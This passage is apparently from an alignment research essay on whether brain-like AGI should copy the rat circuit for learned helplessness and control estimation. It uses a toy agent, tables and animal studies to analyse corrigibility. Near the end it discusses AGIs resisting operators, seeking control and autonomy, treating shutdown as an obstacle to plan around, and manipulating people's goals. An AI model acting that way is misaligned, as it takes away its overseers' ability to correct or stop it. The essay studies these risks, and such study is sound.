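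It is harder to decide whether to keep, alter or omit a wish for control. Byrnes thinks an AGI needs innate curiosity early in training, when it knows too little to see why information is useful. Later it can seek information because it has learned that this helps. The same could be true of a wish for control. A young agent that enjoyed having effects would try many actions and learn what they do, and an experienced agent could seek control only when it was useful. If so, a designer might need to include the wish at first but could remove it later.

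If Byrnes is right about what developers will do, the most likely kind of brain-like AGI would estimate its control well but have no default passivity for the estimate to suppress. Omitting the passivity would take no effort, whereas someone who wanted to keep it would have to work out how the circuit operates and persuade developers to copy it.

### A toy agent

A toy agent can show how the parts interact. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience and not fitted to any animal. At each step the agent either acts or does nothing, and its chance of doing nothing is:

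passivity = 1 / (1 + exp[−(s × (1 − k × w) − 2)])

Here, s is the stress that has built up, w is the agent's estimate of its control (from 0 to 1), and k is how strongly that estimate suppresses the effect of stress. When the stress left after suppression equals 2, the agent is passive half the time.

Suppose s is 4 and k is 1. An agent that has control and estimates its control at 0.9 has 4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.4 units of stress left, so its passivity is 1 / (1 + exp[1.6]) = 0.17. An agent that has no control and estimates its control at 0.1 has 3.6 units left, so its passivity is 0.83.

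| Version of the agent | Passivity with control | Passivity without control | Nearest case in rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (s = 4, k = 1) | 0.17 | 0.83 | Males with and without control over shock |
| No suppression (s = 4, k = 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 | Males with a silenced prefrontal cortex |
| No stress (s = 0) | 0.12 | 0.12 | Unshocked rats |
| Estimate fixed at 1 (s = 4, k = 1) | 0.12 | 0.12 | Perhaps yoked males with a drug-activated prefrontal cortex |

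The agent becomes passive as stress builds up. When its estimate of control is 0.1, its passivity is 0.12 at the start, 0.45 at a stress of 2 and 0.83 at a stress of 4. Mice behave somewhat similarly. In *Basomedial amygdala activity in mice reflects specific and general aversion uncontrollability*, mice received mild shocks in an arena with two compartments. Over the first five trials, mice that could not escape the shocks crossed between compartments about as often as those that could. After that, they crossed less often, while the mice that could escape crossed more often. The toy agent could reproduce this decline through rising stress or a falling estimate of control, so we cannot tell from this experiment which one caused it in the mice.

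Giving up saves effort but delays the discovery that circumstances have changed. Suppose nothing an agent does works for 100 steps. An agent with a passivity of 0.83 acts on about 17 of those steps, and one with a passivity of 0.12 acts on about 88. If an escape then opens, the more passive agent takes about six steps on average to try anything, while the other takes about one.

### Comparing the options

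The table compares five changes a designer could make. The entries are inferences from the toy agent and from experiments on animals and people. Nobody knows whether such an AGI could suffer, so the last column assumes that it could.

| Option | Competence | Learning from correction | Persistence in futile effort | Possible suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Normal with control, impaired after long uncontrollable stress | Good when corrections clearly depend on its actions, worse when they are harsh and seem random | Low | During uncontrollable stress and perhaps for some time afterwards |
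| Omit the suppressor | Impaired after any long stress | Poor under stress, even when corrections are clear | Low, but it abandons useful efforts too | Probably more than with everything kept |
| Omit the passive default | Probably normal | Stress does not make it passive | Depends on how well it plans | Distress may continue without visible signs |
| Fix or bias the estimate | Worse whenever the estimate is wrong | Poor, because it misjudges what its actions caused | High if the estimate is too high, low if it is too low | Less helplessness or more, depending on the direction |
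| Change which outcomes count | Depends on the choice of outcomes | Possibly good, if corrections still affect learning | Low for the outcomes that count | Perhaps less distress over the excluded outcomes |

One reason to keep the whole circuit is that it works in male rats, but it might behave differently in a machine. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes warns against slavishly copying human instincts, which developed in people with human bodies and cultures, living at human speed. Passivity depends on prolonged exposure, and if an AGI ran much faster than a brain, an hour of harsh correction might be far more prolonged for it than an hour of shock is for a rat. Byrnes would keep the social drives behind compassion and the desire for approval but leave out the enjoyment of an enemy's suffering. A designer could be just as selective about default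 passivity.

Omitting only the suppressor has no obvious benefit. The agent would resemble the female rats that ended their shocks but later behaved as if they had lacked control. A partial failure would also matter, because halving k in the toy agent raises its passivity when it has control from 0.17 to 0.55. Someone who copied the passive response accurately but the pathway from the cortex badly could therefore produce an agent that often gives up on things it could do.

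Omitting the passive default avoids this risk. The agent would mainly lose protection against wasted effort, which planning could replace. An agent that correctly predicts that an action isn't worth the effort has a reason to stop, whether or not it is stressed. The toy agent made 88 attempts in 100 futile steps, but this exaggerates the problem because the agent has no planner.

The effect on suffering is less clear. In male rats, control prevents passivity without reducing the hormonal response to shock, so an animal can be active and still under considerable stress. An AGI without the passive response might keep working normally while receiving strongly aversive signals, and its operators would lose one sign that something was wrong. Reducing those signals would address the suffering more directly. Pain is in Byrnes's Category B, so a designer might omit it too. In the toy agent, s would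 then stay at zero, and neither the passive default nor its suppressor would have any effect.

A designer could alter the estimate of control everywhere, or alter only the signal that suppresses passivity and leave the estimate used for planning alone. Fixing that signal at 1 gives the toy agent a passivity of 0.12 with or without control, the same as omitting the passive default. Fixing the estimate everywhere would do more harm. Suppose a manager approves half of an agent's reports at random. An agent certain that it controls the outcome would look for whatever it had done to win approval, and might adopt pointless habits of wording. If it were instead certain that it lacked control, it would not look for a pattern even if the manager chose which reports to approve for good reasons.

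A mild upward bias in perceived control might be useful, because an agent that expects to succeed tries more and so gets more evidence. Adding 0.3 to the toy agent's estimate lowers its passivity when it has no control from 0.83 to 0.60. The drawback is that the agent also tries more in situations where nothing works.

### Which outcomes should count?

A designer might want an AGI to care about control over its work but not over whether people interrupt it. Suppose the toy agent's control is 0.9 over its task and 0.1 over interruptions. If its estimate of control, w, averages the two, w is 0.5 and its passivity at a stress of 4 is 0.50. If only the task counts, w is 0.9 and its passivity is 0.17, so the agent could accept interruptions without becoming helpless. If it also valued control, leaving interruptions out of the estimate would give it less reason to resist them.

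But the agent would still have to learn from interruptions, or it would repeat the mistakes that led to them. Its planning model would also need to predict them. Only the estimate of control that governs passivity, and any reward for having control, should exclude interruptions.

A program would also need a way to recognise an interruption. In Byrnes's scheme, the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts, so a programmer could not simply tell it to ignore corrections. The programmer could supply a signal whenever someone pressed a particular button, and a Thought Assessor could learn to predict that signal. That might work for the button but not for a colleague's polite suggestion that the agent should stop. It is hard to predict how the agent would generalise.

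Another option is to design the AGI to value people's control instead of its own. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes finds this kind of goal hard to define, because people's goals are partly undetermined and others can change them. If an AGI persuades someone to want something easy and then provides it, the person gets what they want but may not have gained control. Byrnes sees no principled line between giving someone good advice and manipulating them.

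### Would a passive AGI be safe?

Making an AGI passive by default could interfere with correcting it, even though an agent that gives up easily seems less likely to fight its operators. Helpless animals, like the rats that struggled to learn the two-crossing escape, are bad at learning new contingencies. A helpless AGI might similarly fail to learn which of its actions people were correcting.

Batsching and colleagues cite the later view that the dogs failed in the shuttle box because they were passive, not because they had trouble learning. Escape experiments cannot easily separate the two, since an animal has to move to show what it has learned. *Anti-inflammatory IL-10 administration rescues depression-associated learning and memory deficits in mice* reports a memory test in male mice that avoids some of this difficulty. The researchers put mice through a helplessness procedure and separated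 those that became helpless from those that did not. A day later, the helpless mice spent as long with a familiar object as with a new one, while the other shocked mice and the unshocked mice preferred the new one. All the groups spent similar amounts of time exploring, so inactivity does not explain the difference.

This experiment has its own weaknesses. Mice that already had poor memories may have been more likely to end up in the helpless group. Recognising an object is also different from learning what an action does. And the impairment depended on microglia, the brain's immune cells, which an AGI would not have.

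A passive agent would learn more slowly from correction even if passivity left its memory and learning intact, because an agent that rarely acts gives people little to correct. In the toy example, the passive agent acted on 17 of 100 steps and the active one on 88, so the passive agent had about a fifth as many chances to learn which actions people objected to.

Passivity also leaves an agent's goals unchanged. When stress falls to zero, the toy agent's passivity drops from 0.83 to 0.12, and the agent resumes whatever it was trying to do before. Operators who relied on passivity for safety would have to keep the agent under stress, which would be cruel if it could suffer.

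### Would an AGI without a control detector want autonomy?

An AGI that could not detect control might still want autonomy, because detecting control and wanting it are different functions. In Byrnes's scheme they also have different sources, since the detector would belong to the Learning Subsystem, while all motivation comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem. Keeping the detector would not create a wish for control, and removing it would leave any innate wish in place, although the agent would then be bad at judging whether it had the control it wanted.

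Byrnes treats early appearance in childhood and large differences between people as signs that a drive is innate. By that test, infants' distress at losing control and people's lasting differences in reactance are some evidence of an innate drive for autonomy. But the test is weak because learned habits can also appear early and vary between people.

Some resistance to direction may come from social drives instead. In his notes on these drives, Byrnes describes a "Provocation Reward", which makes people want to pick fights with their enemies, and an "Approval Reward", which makes them want their friends and idols to think well of them. A teenager might defy a teacher for both reasons, regardless of the prefrontal cortex's estimate of control. An AGI with similar drives could resist its operators even if its designer left out every part of the rat's circuit. Byrnes would omit the Provocation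 Reward but keep some version of the Approval Reward, so the agent's behaviour would depend partly on whose approval it wanted.

Even an AGI with no innate wish for control might seek it as a means to other goals. Byrnes argues that a capable planner would treat a possible shutdown as another obstacle to plan around. However, Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions the leading arguments that capable agents would seek power.
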